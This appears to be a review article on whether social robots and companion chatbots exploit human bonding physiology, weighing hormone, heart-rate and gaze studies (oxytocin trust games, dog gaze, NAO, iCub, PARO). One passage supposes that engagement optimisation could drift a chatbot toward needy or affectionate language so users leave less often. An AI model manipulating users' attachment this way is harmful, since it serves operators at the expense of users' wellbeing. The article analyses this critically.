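# Can AI systems exploit human bonding physiology, and what evidence shows it

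## What bonding physiology is and what would count as exploiting it

Bonding physiology is the set of hormonal, nervous and brain processes that accompany forming and keeping close relationships. In mammals, these processes respond to touch, warmth, eye contact, voice and the signals of an infant that needs care. These cues normally come from another animal, but social robots and companion apps imitate some of them. Social robots, which engineers have built since the 1990s, are physical machines that interact with people through movement, touch, gaze or speech. Companion apps, which companies now sell, are chatbots that play the part of a friend, partner or confidant.

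Researchers have used saliva samples, heart monitors and questionnaires to test whether machine imitations of bonding cues affect the body. Exploitation requires more than such an effect, and here means selecting a cue because it sets off a bonding response that benefits the system or its operator and harms the user. A robot that calms a frightened child before a vaccination does not meet that definition, even if it works through the same hormones as a parent's hug.

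### Oxytocin, cortisol and the heartbeat

Nerve cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, make the hormone oxytocin. They release it into the blood through the pituitary gland, and it makes the womb contract during labour and lets milk flow when an infant suckles. They also release it inside the brain, where it changes how other circuits respond.

The idea that oxytocin is involved in relationships grew out of its role in birth. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, trace it to a 1979 experiment in which infusing oxytocin into the brain triggered maternal behaviour in virgin female rats, provided they had first received oestrogen. The effective dose exceeded the total amount of oxytocin in a rat's brain, and some laboratories could not repeat the result. Later work studied prairie voles, small North American rodents that live in lasting pairs.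 A female who received oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a particular male without having mated with him, and a drug that blocks oxytocin could prevent the preference that mating normally produces.

When a person is under threat, the hypothalamus signals the pituitary, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol, a stress hormone that frees up energy. Cortisol in saliva peaks roughly twenty to thirty minutes after the stressor begins. It also follows a daily rhythm, peaking shortly after waking and declining towards night, so an evening sample will usually be lower than a morning one regardless of what happened in between. Cortisol is relevant to bonding because trusted company can dampen the stress response.

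That connection is hard to establish. In *Affectionate touch and diurnal oxytocin levels*, Schneider and colleagues collected repeated saliva samples from nearly 250 people over two days during Germany's first wave of COVID-19. People who reported affectionate touch had lower cortisol, and when touch was more intense than usual for them, their oxytocin was higher and their anxiety lower. But the study didn't assign people to touch or no touch, so it can't show that touch caused these differences. Calm people may cuddle more, or a loved one's presence may have the same effects with or without contact. The analysis also found no evidence that oxytocin explained the association between touch and cortisol.

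Experiments can also mislead when researchers confuse an acute change in a hormone (over one encounter) with its baseline level (over days). In one much-cited study, healthy men went through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic, with or without a friend's support and with or without a nasal dose of oxytocin. Other researchers cite it for the finding that the men given both support and oxytocin had the lowest cortisol. Leng and colleagues point out that the groups' cortisol levels already differed before the stress began. Cortisol rose least in the men who had a friend and a placebo. Confusing level with change can therefore lead researchers to attribute an effect of the friend's support to oxytocin.

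The third common measure is heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. It reflects the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, gut and sweat glands without conscious control. One branch of this system speeds the heart up for action, and another slows it at rest, mainly through the vagus nerve. A healthy heart speeds up slightly on each in-breath and slows on each out-breath, and this effect is stronger when the vagus nerve is active. Heart rate variability is therefore a rough sign of how calm or activated the body is. It is very rough in some settings, because speaking, standing up and slow breathing all shift it with no change in feeling. If one group strokes a robot in silence and another chats with a person, their heart rate variability will differ partly because the talkers breathe differently.

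### What makes someone an attachment figure

None of these measures can show by itself that a person has bonded with anything. Researchers judge that mostly from behaviour, usually using attachment theory. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory from the 1950s onwards to explain why young children protest so fiercely when they lose a caregiver. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth then worked out how to observe attachment, most famously by having a parent leave a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and watching how the child reacted when the parent returned.

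An attachment figure, in this theory, is someone a person seeks to be near and turns to for comfort when frightened or hurt. The figure also serves as a "secure base", so a toddler explores a playground more boldly when her father is on the bench. Separation from the figure causes distress. Biologists use similar criteria for animals. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, a study of male prairie voles, defines a pair bond by selective closeness to the partner, aggression towards strangers, preferential mating and high distress when separated.

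In attachment theory, a person attaches to a particular individual, so a user who would happily swap one chatbot for another of the same quality likes chatbots but is not attached to one. Heavy use does not prove attachment either, since people can want a thing more and more without enjoying it more. The theory also sets no conditions on how the attachment figure feels or behaves, and children attach even to neglectful parents. A person could therefore in principle attach to a machine that feels nothing, and whether the machine cared would not affect whether the person's bond was real.

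### Why oxytocin is not a love hormone

Oxytocin's popular name, the "love hormone", is inaccurate. A rise in oxytocin after someone interacts with a machine is therefore not enough to show that they have bonded with it.

Oxytocin also rises under stress. Physiologists have seen it go up in rats during restraint and forced swimming, so a higher reading after meeting a robot could reflect comfort, alarm or exertion. A fall is just as hard to interpret. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek, 2020) reports that when young adults spent time with a robot seal, their salivary oxytocin fell while their mood improved and their pain eased.

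Oxytocin's effects also vary with the situation and the animal. Leng and colleagues report that oxytocin in the brain increased sexual behaviour and aggression in squirrel monkeys, but only in dominant males. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) lists human studies that link it to envy, gloating and ethnocentrism. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* found that a nasal dose raised people's trust in members of their own group but not in outsiders. Oxytocin may mainly reduce anxiety, which could explain some of this variation, because how a less anxious animal behaves depends on what it was anxious about. Few studies have controlled for this effect on anxiety.

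The best-tested claim is that oxytocin makes people trust each other. It dates from a 2005 *Nature* paper by Kosfeld and colleagues, who used a standard economic experiment called the trust game. An investor receives 12 units of money and can send any number of them to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much, if any, to return, so the size of the investment measures trust. Men who had sniffed oxytocin invested 9.6 units on average, compared with 8.1 for men who had sniffed a placebo. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

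Nave and colleagues pooled this study with the six replication attempts they knew of, for a total of 481 people. The combined effect was tiny, at 0.077 standard deviations, and could easily be zero (95% confidence interval −0.124 to 0.278). Their method favored finding an effect, because they left out two conditions in which the original researchers had suggested that oxytocin might not raise trust, and they did not correct for unpublished failures.

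They also describe a study in which participants filled in a questionnaire about their sexual habits and fantasies and returned it in an envelope that they could seal and tape. Only 7% of the oxytocin group sealed and taped their envelopes, against 80% of the placebo group, which seemed to show an enormous effect on trust. But the experimenter knew who had received oxytocin. When the same laboratory ran the test twice more without the experimenter knowing, the effect disappeared. Robot studies may have the same problem, because a person hugging a robot always knows it, and the experimenter usually does too.

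In 2020, Declerck, Boone and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Oxytocin and Trust*. The team, which included Ernst Fehr, senior author on the 2005 paper, registered its hypothesis in advance and collected data on 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men first sat around a table together, as in the original experiment, while others never met. Oxytocin did not increase trust among those who had met. Among those who had not, it appeared to increase trust in men who were distrustful to begin with, but the team had not predicted this pattern and told readers to treat it with caution.

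Fehr and three colleagues then tested that pattern directly and published the result in August 2026. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, they recruited 359 men with a low disposition to trust, and those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those who received a placebo. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll and colleagues tested 211 new participants, pooled them with 321 from the 2020 study, and found an effect too small to interest most laboratories, regardless of participants' baseline trust. The two results may be compatible. The Zurich team kept its players strictly anonymous, while Kroll and colleagues were replicating the 2005 experiment, in which players had some contact beforehand, but it is a guess that this explains the difference. The general claim that oxytocin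 makes people trusting has failed, though it may still increase trust among distrustful men in anonymous settings.

Defenders of oxytocin could blame the spray, since researchers disagree about how much of a nasal dose reaches the brain. Nave and colleagues found only one human experiment that reported a rise in oxytocin in spinal fluid after a nasal dose. It had three treated subjects, and the rise appeared only after 75 minutes, when most behavioural tests are already over. But *Oxytocin: a neglected hormone in pituitary disease*, a review for endocrinologists, argues that the nasal route does deliver the hormone to the brain and that its effects there peak at around 45 minutes. If little of the dose reaches the brain, the failed trust experiments are weaker evidence about oxytocin than they seem, but the claim about trust would still lack good support.

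Prairie voles can form pair bonds without the receptor through which oxytocin mainly acts, although decades of drug experiments had suggested otherwise. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to produce three separate lines of voles without the receptor. After a week of living with a partner, the mutant voles preferred to huddle with that partner rather than a stranger, much as normal voles do. The mutant mothers also nursed, although fewer of their pups survived and the survivors weighed less.

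The mutant voles lacked the oxytocin receptor from conception, so other systems may have compensated during development, and oxytocin can also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) later found in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* that mutants showed a weaker preference for their partners after a shorter time together, but still formed one when given longer. *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, in The Transmitter, reports that mutants were also slower to form same-sex friendships, and that these friendships were less stable. So oxytocin seems to speed up and stabilize bonding, at least in voles, but a bond can form without oxytocin's main receptor. An unchanged oxytocin level would therefore not rule out attachment to a machine.

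### Measuring oxytocin

All of this assumes that researchers can measure oxytocin reliably, and many published studies have not done so.

Blood gives the most direct reading of oxytocin, but needles are stressful. Saliva is easier to collect, so it is popular in studies of touch and of robots. Urine accumulates over an hour or more, so it blurs short events together. Whatever the fluid, most laboratories use an immunoassay. In the classic version, the technician adds a known amount of labelled oxytocin and an antibody that binds it. Any oxytocin already in the sample competes for the antibody, so the less labelled oxytocin binds, the more oxytocin the sample contained.

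Blood plasma, however, contains many large proteins, and some of them stick to the antibody. They also keep the labelled oxytocin from binding, which makes the result falsely high. Extraction prevents this by removing the large molecules before the assay, but it takes time and money, and many researchers have skipped it.

Leng and colleagues found that ten of the twenty most-cited papers on oxytocin measurement used unextracted plasma and reported average levels between 198 and 475 picograms per millilitre (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Five used extracted plasma and reported averages between 1.6 and 11 picograms per millilitre. People's oxytocin levels do not differ a hundredfold, so the choice of procedure produced the gap.

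In many assays, oxytocin values from extracted and unextracted plasma do not correlate, so dividing the unextracted values by a hundred would not correct their inflation. Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust*, added known quantities of oxytocin to plasma and ran the two most common commercial assays. Nave and colleagues recount that neither kit detected the increase without extraction, but both did with it. A robot study that used unextracted plasma could therefore miss a real response or report one that did not occur.

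Saliva has the same problem in a milder form. Keith Kendrick, who reviewed the touch study by Schneider and colleagues, noted that one widely used kit generally gives baselines under 10 picograms per millilitre in extracted saliva and up to 200 in unextracted saliva. In one study of women who had recently given birth, extracted and unextracted measurements correlated at only 0.32 to 0.38.

Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, has so far produced conflicting results too, although it should be able to settle such disputes. One group treated plasma chemically to free any oxytocin stuck to proteins and reported totals of 500 to 1,200 picograms per millilitre, which seemed to confirm the high readings. A second group repeated the treatment, used a more precise instrument, and at first also saw high levels. The apparent oxytocin disappeared when they narrowed the range of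 masses they would accept, because the signal had come from other molecules of almost the same mass.

Even a perfect blood measurement would not show how much oxytocin is acting in the brain, where it affects bonding, because the hormone does not readily cross between the brain and the blood. Nave and colleagues identified four human studies that measured oxytocin in both plasma and spinal fluid, and only one found that the two levels were correlated across people. Some events release oxytocin into the brain and the blood at the same time, so a well-timed measurement of a change in blood or saliva provides some evidence about what is happening in the brain, though it is weak. A single baseline sample provides even weaker evidence.

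### Four steps from a cue to exploitation

With these limits in view, a charge that a machine exploits human bonding physiology breaks down into four claims:

1. A cue from the machine evokes a bodily response.
2. That response changes what the person feels or does.
3. Someone, or some training process, selected the cue because it has this effect.
4. The person is worse off as a result.

Showing that a cue evokes a response requires a comparison. Studies should randomly assign people to meet the machine with or without the cue, because almost any new experience changes cortisol and heart rate. The best control is the same robot with its gaze or movement switched off. If a study measures oxytocin, the laboratory should time its samples to match how quickly oxytocin levels change, and extract the samples before analyzing them.

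It is harder to show that the bodily response changes how people feel or what they choose. If a hug from a robot lowers cortisol and lifts mood, the drop in cortisol may have lifted the mood, or the pleasantness of the hug may have caused both. The clearest test is to block the response and see whether the effect disappears. Geva and colleagues mention an animal experiment in which petting raised the animals' pain threshold and a drug that blocks oxytocin abolished the benefit. Blocking studies are much harder to run in people. A weaker alternative is to check whether the people with the larger bodily responses also show the largest changes in feelings or choices. Such a link would be suggestive, but it could have other causes.

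Saliva samples can't show whether a cue was selected for its effect on users, because selection happens while the product is being developed. The relevant evidence is in design documents, in experiments where a company shows users two versions and keeps the one that holds them longer, and in the signals that developers reward during training. Selection doesn't require anyone at the company to know about oxytocin. Under engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a system to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it, a chatbot could drift towards needy or affectionate language simply because people leave less often when it talks that way. That drift would count as selection. A cue would not count if a designer copied it from a pet because it looked sweet and nobody ever tested its pull on users.

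A product harms its users if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. If heavy users are lonely, the product may have isolated them, or they may have sought it out because they were already lonely. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to use the product or not for several weeks and tracking outcomes such as loneliness, sleep, spending and time with other people. Dogs are a useful comparison because selective breeding may well have favoured those whose gaze stirs their owners, yet most owners do not seem worse off for it.

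Suppose a careful trial finds higher oxytocin and lower cortisol after twenty minutes with a moving robot than after twenty minutes with a motionless one. That is good evidence for the first claim, but it does not show that the hormones changed how anyone felt, and the history of the trust experiments is a reason not to assume they did. The result also does not show why the robot moves as it does, or whether users go home rested or cancel dinner with a friend to stay longer.

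A null result also does not show that a product is harmless. A companion app could lead users to lose money and friendships through ordinary persuasion, without changing their hormone levels. That harm might be more serious than exploitation of bonding physiology, but evidence about bonding physiology would not establish it.

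## Eye contact with dogs and with robots

Engineers can easily make a robot look at people. Research on dogs is the main reason to think its gaze might affect people's bonding hormones.

In 2015, a Japanese team led by Miho Nagasawa reported in *Science* that dogs and their owners raise each other's oxytocin by looking at each other. The team proposed a feedback loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner strokes the dog and talks to it more, and the dog's own oxytocin then rises, so it gazes more. The team suggested that dogs acquired this loop during domestication. If so, dogs have evolved a cue that acts on human bonding physiology, and a robot with the right eyes might act on it in the same way.

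### The dog experiments

In the first experiment, dogs and owners spent 30 minutes together, and the team measured oxytocin in their urine before and after. Hand-reared wolves and their owners went through the same procedure. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners for a long time and in those dogs' owners. It did not rise in pairs where the dog gazed only briefly, or in the wolf pairs. Across 28 dogs, the length of the dog's gaze correlated at 0.53 with the change in the owner's oxytocin. Across 11 wolves, the correlation was not significant.

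The animals chose how long to gaze, so this experiment can't show that gazing caused the rise. Affectionate owners might both get longer looks and produce more oxytocin. The second experiment came closer to a causal test. The team gave dogs a nasal dose of either oxytocin or saline and put each one in a room with its owner and two strangers. Female dogs gazed at their owners more after oxytocin, and their owners' oxytocin rose, although the owners had received no dose.

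Male dogs did not gaze more. Nagasawa told Smithsonian magazine that oxytocin may also have made the males more alert to the strangers, which could have offset any urge to look at their owners. This explanation is possible, but it came after the fact, and the proposed loop does not predict a difference between the sexes.

The same group later tested Japanese breeds that are genetically closer to wolves. *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner* (Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that oxytocin made these dogs gaze more too. Strangers were again in the room, this time to make the situation more stressful. In a commentary on that paper, Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) ask whether the oxytocin released during mutual gaze reflects reward or a response to stress. Urine samples alone can't distinguish the two, because oxytocin also rises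 under stress.

### Problems with the dog loop

The claim about domestication depends on dogs differing from wolves, and the evidence for that difference is weak. In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data from the first experiment and found that oxytocin had risen in women who owned either animal and had stayed flat or fallen slightly in men. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners, so the apparent effect of species could be an effect of the owner's sex. The sex difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but it was much larger than the difference between dog and wolf owners (p = 0.66).

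The original analysis also treated a significant correlation in dogs and a non-significant one in wolves as evidence that the two species differ, but the wolf sample was too small to support that conclusion. When Kekecs and colleagues drew random samples of 11 from the dog data, where the correlation was known to exist, they failed to detect it in 71% of the samples. When they tested directly whether the correlation differed between dogs and wolves, they found no significant difference. They estimated that a proper test would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs.

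Fiset and Plourde (2015) raise different objections in a commentary also called *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*. They argue that if domestication gave dogs the loop, it should appear in dogs generally, yet the pairs with short gazes showed no rise in oxytocin. Individual dogs might instead learn that gazing at people brings rewards. They also note that at least one member of the research team took part with his own two dogs, even though participants were not supposed to know the experiment's purpose.

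None of this rules out a loop between some dogs and some owners. Several other studies have found that owners' blood oxytocin rises after they stroke, play with and talk to their dogs. But *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019), an independent test with better controls, found no such rise. On separate days, each of 20 women spent 15 minutes cuddling her own dog, a dog she knew slightly, or a furry toy dog. In another condition, she stroked her own dog with an artificial hand while facing away and wearing dark glasses, which prevented eye contact.

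Urinary oxytocin did not change reliably in the women or the dogs in any condition, and individual readings varied a lot. Oxytocin rose by more than 10% in 13 of the 20 women after they cuddled their own dogs, but also in 12 of 19 after they cuddled the toy. Without the toy condition, researchers could easily have attributed those 13 rises to the dog.

This null result also has weaknesses. The laboratory extracted its samples, but it got inconsistent values when it re-measured stored urine months later, and that noise could have hidden a small effect. The study also didn't single out dogs that gaze for a long time, and the Japanese team had reported a rise only for those dogs. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general effect of friendly contact with a dog than against an effect of long mutual gaze.

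The gaze experiments don't establish that bonds between dogs and people rely on the hormonal mechanisms of parent-child bonds, and they are a weak basis for predicting the effects of a robot's gaze. *Mechanisms of Social Attachment Between Children and Pet Dogs*, a 2024 review, still describes dog-human bonds as relying on those mechanisms, which may turn out to be true.

### What happens when a robot looks at someone

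Robots suit gaze experiments better than dogs do because the researcher can control a robot's gaze. That gaze might capture attention, raise arousal or set off a hormonal bonding loop, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

Most of the work on arousal comes from one laboratory at Tampere University in Finland. In *Making eye contact with a robot*, Kiilavuori, Sariola and colleagues (2021) seated 42 people in front of a window that could switch between opaque and transparent. Either a person or NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a simple plastic face, sat behind the window, which cleared for three seconds at a time. The person or robot faced the participant on half the trials, and on the other half the head was turned 65 degrees to the side.

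The team recorded skin conductance, facial muscle activity and heart rate. Skin conductance rises with arousal because the sweat glands become more active, but it doesn't show whether the arousal is pleasant. Electrodes on the face measured activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile and the one that furrows the brow. Heart rate slows for a few seconds when something catches a person's attention.

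Participants responded to the robot's gaze on all of these measures. Their skin conductance was higher when NAO faced them, with an effect size of 0.40, compared with 0.56 for a human's gaze. (The effect size is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The gap was wider in raw units, with the robot's gaze raising skin conductance about a third as much as the human's. The effect size for the smile muscle was 0.65 for the robot and 1.02 for the human. Participants' hearts slowed more under direct gaze, with no clear difference between robot and human.

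Because the control was the same robot with its head turned, the novelty of meeting a robot can't explain these results. But participants saw NAO's full face only when it looked at them, so some of the effect could come from seeing a face rather than being looked at. Kiilavuori and colleagues think this is unlikely, because earlier studies in which people moved only their eyes produced similar responses.

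Participants also reported feeling better when NAO looked at them (6.55 on a nine-point scale) than when it looked away (5.42), but no more aroused, even though their skin response changed. So the gaze altered both a bodily response and a feeling, but the experiment can't show that one caused the other. The smiles are ambiguous too, because people smile out of politeness as well as pleasure.

Two later experiments from the same laboratory had mixed results. Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot*, tested 68 people and found no effect of NAO's gaze on skin conductance. Linnunsalo and Hietanen (2026), in *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, found a small effect in a preregistered experiment with 113 people.

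| Study | People tested | Skin conductance | Smile muscle | Slowing of the heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiilavuori and colleagues, 2021 | 42 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Greater under direct gaze |
| Linnunsalo and colleagues, 2023 | 68 | No significant effect | About 0.54 | Longer under direct gaze, but only in people told the robot was remote-controlled |
| Linnunsalo and Hietanen, 2026 | 113 | 0.24 | 0.46 | No significant effect |

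The smile response is the most consistent of the three. A robot's gaze probably raises arousal a little, but the largest of these studies found a smaller effect than the first, and another laboratory should repeat the work. The 2026 study may have found no heart response because participants had got used to NAO, having already watched it through 24 trials in which it and a person looked at or away from each other. In a parallel experiment with the same design, a human's gaze had no effect on the heart either.

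### Whether people need to feel seen

With human partners, much of the response depends on believing that the other person can see you. Chen, Helminen and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes*, found that direct gaze affected skin conductance and heart rate only when participants felt that the other person was watching them. The effects vanished when participants believed the person couldn't see them and when they watched a recorded video. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the face in much the same way in each condition, so the difference was not due to where they looked.

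Something similar seems to happen with robots. Linnunsalo and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which participants responded less strongly to the robot NAO when they falsely believed a one-way window kept it from seeing them than when they thought it could see them. In Tampere University's *Study predicts smooth interaction between humans and robots*, Jari Hietanen, who directed the research, said that people know the robot is a lifeless machine but instinctively treat it as if it could see them.

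The 2023 experiment tested whether people also need to think the robot acts on its own. The researchers told one group that NAO was an autonomous social robot and the other that it was a remote-controlled device. Both groups showed the smile response and a stronger early brain response to the face, about 160 milliseconds after the robot came into view. A later brain response, associated with attention to things that matter to the viewer, was larger for direct gaze only in the group that thought NAO was autonomous (effect size 0.42). People may therefore smile back at a face more or less automatically, while deeper engagement depends on whether they think the robot acts on its own.

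Infants apparently respond as well. *Robots' eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which infants aged six to eight months recognised the significance of eye contact from a humanoid robot. They can't have learned much about what robots are, but they may have taken this one for a living thing.

Kiilavuori and colleagues cite earlier work in which viewers' bodily arousal did not depend on whether an animated face looked at them or away. A companion app's avatar might therefore have little effect of this kind just by looking at the user. It could have more if the user believed that it was watching through the camera, or if it responded to what the user did. This is a guess based on the window experiments, which used a robot with scripted movements and no conversation. A robot running on a language model could time its glances to what a person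 says, which might well make people feel more seen.

### Attention and decisions

The evidence that robot gaze captures attention is stronger, partly because a second laboratory has found this effect with a different robot. Agnieszka Wykowska's group at the Italian Institute of Technology works with iCub, a humanoid robot with moving eyes. In one experiment, people looked at iCub's face longer when it made eye contact, and they followed its gaze to an object only if it had looked at them first.

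The group then asked whether this affects what people do. In *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity* (2021), Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues recorded people's brain activity with electrodes while they played Chicken against iCub. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or keep going. There were 40 participants, according to *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot* from Neuroscience News. Before each decision, iCub either looked at the player or looked away.

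Players took longer to decide after the robot iCub looked at them. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option and acts once the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The delay was consistent with a higher threshold, meaning that players needed more evidence before deciding. Eye contact was also associated with more synchronised alpha activity, a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second that researchers often link to filtering out distractions. Players who mostly saw the robot look away were more likely to adopt a self-oriented strategy.

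The robot and the game were the same in both conditions, so iCub's presence alone can't explain the delay. Whether the delay is good or bad depends on the setting. IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot* suggests that robots with social signals could help in the care of children or older people but might distract factory workers or air traffic controllers.

Gaze may also influence how people treat a robot. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), participants saw a robot over what they believed was a live video link. They could help it by giving it correct information, or try to win a reward for themselves by giving it false information. People who had just deceived the robot became more honest after it made eye contact, while those who had been honest did not change. The researchers didn't show that a bodily response produced this change in behaviour.

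### No hormonal evidence for robot gaze

None of these robot experiments measured oxytocin or cortisol, so they provide no evidence that a robot's gaze sets off a hormonal bonding loop. Their arousal results aren't evidence of one either, because skin conductance also rises when people are startled or uneasy.

The exposures to the robot were also very short. In the 2021 Tampere experiment, the robot looked directly at each participant ten times for three seconds each, or 30 seconds in total. The dog-owner pairs spent half an hour together, with touch and talk as well as gaze. A null hormone result after 30 seconds would be weak evidence about the hormonal effects of living with a robot that looks at its owner every day.

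In the proposed dog loop, the owner's affection raises the dog's oxytocin, which makes the dog gaze more. A robot has no oxytocin, so its software would have to supply that half of the loop, for example by making the robot look at people longer when they stroke it. Engineers could build this, but NAO's head turned on a schedule, whatever the participant did.

Researchers have also studied robots that combine eye contact with other social cues, including LOVOT, a home robot they chose partly because it meets a person's gaze, and an expressive version of the humanoid robot Pepper. Any response to these robots could therefore be due to something other than eye contact.

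## Touching a robot: the PARO seal and hugging machines

Several experiments with robots that people stroke or hug took hormone samples, which the gaze experiments did not. Accounts of human bonding link oxytocin closely to touch, so these experiments are a good place to look for a surge of the hormone caused by robots, but oxytocin fell in the best known of them.

### The PARO experiment

PARO is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, made at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It has touch sensors under its fur, and when someone strokes it, it moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes. It also seeks eye contact and makes sounds like a seal pup. Its makers intended it to calm patients and stir their emotions. US regulators classed it as a medical device in 2009.

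Geva and colleagues randomly assigned 83 healthy young adults to a PARO group (63 people) or a control group (20 people) that never encountered the robot. An experimenter strapped a heating plate to each person's forearm and found the temperatures that the person rated 4 and 6 out of 10 for pain. Everyone then took three pain tests at those temperatures. The PARO group took a baseline test before the robot appeared, then two more tests in varying order, one with a hand on PARO and one with it active in the room but without touching it. The control group took all three tests without a robot.

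Touching PARO eased pain. Pain ratings for the milder heat fell from 1.4 at baseline to 0.8 with a hand on the robot, but did not fall reliably when PARO was only nearby. Ratings for the stronger heat fell from 5.1 to 4.1 with PARO nearby and to 3.1 with a hand on it. But the controls' ratings for the stronger heat also fell, from 5.7 to 4.3 and then 4.8, so people seem to rate this heat lower after the first test even without a robot. The drop with PARO nearby was no bigger than that. The extra relief from touching is more convincing, because the same people went through both conditions.

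Stroking a robot may simply be a better distraction than looking at one. People also knew when they were touching PARO, and some may have rated their pain lower because they guessed that touching it was supposed to help.

The team also took saliva samples and asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 at four points in the hour-long session. The table gives the averages, with oxytocin in picograms per millilitre.

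| When | Oxytocin, PARO group | Oxytocin, controls | Happiness, PARO group | Happiness, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes after arrival | 29.0 | 28.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| After the baseline pain test | No significant change | No significant change | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| After a ten-minute activity | 26.6 | 28.4 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| After the last pain test | 23.1 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

By the end, oxytocin had fallen by about a fifth in the PARO group and had barely changed in the controls. People with lower oxytocin at that point were more eager to meet PARO again (correlation of −0.46) and tended to have had slightly more relief from mild pain.

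### Why oxytocin might have fallen

Geva and colleagues explain the fall as stress relief. Oxytocin rises under stress, and according to a meta-analysis they cite, even an unfamiliar laboratory can raise it. On this account, everyone arrived with raised oxytocin, and PARO lowered it by putting people at ease, while the controls stayed on alert. They also suggest that people see robots as outsiders and that lower oxytocin makes them less wary of outsiders. That idea relies on experiments with nasal oxytocin, which have a poor record of replication.

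The controls spent the same hour in the laboratory, so the passage of time can't explain the fall. The assay probably can't either, because the team extracted its samples, and random measurement error would have made both groups' readings noisier rather than lowering one group's.

The control group is a bigger problem, because its members had no soft toy to hold and no pleasant surprise halfway through. The study therefore compared PARO with nothing, and almost any enjoyable object might have had the same effect on oxytocin.

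During the ten-minute activity, only half of the PARO group met the robot. The other half read an article about the astronomer Maria Mitchell, as the controls did. Yet the paper reports that oxytocin fell in the PARO group as a whole after this activity. If the readers' oxytocin stayed level, as the controls' did, then it must have fallen by about twice the group average in the people who met PARO. That is possible, because the whole group's oxytocin had fallen by roughly that much by the end of the session, but the paper does not report the two halves separately. It also describes the difference between the PARO group and the controls after the activity as highly significant, but the test statistic it gives (t = 0.75) is far too small for that, so only the difference at the end of the session is credible.

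The link between low oxytocin and liking PARO is weaker than it looks, because the correlation uses people's final oxytocin level rather than how far it had fallen. People who felt better able to communicate with PARO already had lower oxytocin than the others before they met the robot (26.4 against 31.6). So people who start with low oxytocin may just get on better with a robot seal, perhaps because they are less tense to begin with.

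Stress relief is still a reasonable guess, and it would also fit an experiment in which people's oxytocin rose when a humanoid robot misbehaved. But the PARO team did not measure cortisol or ask people how stressed they felt, so its data can't confirm the explanation.

### How much the robot's behaviour matters

If PARO works through social contact, it should work less well as a lifeless object. *Interaction Matters* (Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek, 2022) tested this by giving 30 people a working PARO to stroke and another 30 a PARO that was switched off, without telling the second group it was a robot.

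Mild pain fell by 1.3 points with the working robot and by 0.2 with the inactive one. Strong pain fell about equally in both groups. Stress ratings fell significantly only in the group with the working robot, but the difference between the groups was not significant, so this is weak evidence that PARO's behaviour reduced stress. The follow-up did not measure hormones, so the oxytocin result still lacks a control with an inactive PARO.

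A Japanese team, Yim, Noguchi and Tanaka (2022), ran a similar test and did measure hormones. *A wearable soft robot that can alleviate the pain and fear* describes their furry robot, which fits in the hand and has three small airbags that inflate so the wearer feels it squeeze back. For one group the robot stayed still, for another it inflated at random, and for a third it inflated whenever the wearer squeezed it. All 66 people in the analysis also went through the heat test without the robot.

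People reported less pain while wearing the robot, but only by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the reduction did not depend on what the robot did. Oxytocin was lower with the robot than without it only in the group whose robot squeezed back, and that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.051). Yim and colleagues call this a downward trend and connect it to the reduction in pain. But the groups whose robots stayed still or moved at random got similar pain relief without that trend, so a fall in oxytocin does not seem necessary for the relief.

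Cortisol fell between the start and end of the session in all three groups. This can't be attributed to the robot, because everyone spent part of the session without it, and growing familiarity or cortisol's daily rhythm could explain the fall. The team also collected saliva only two minutes after the heat ended, which was poor timing for detecting a cortisol response to the robot itself.

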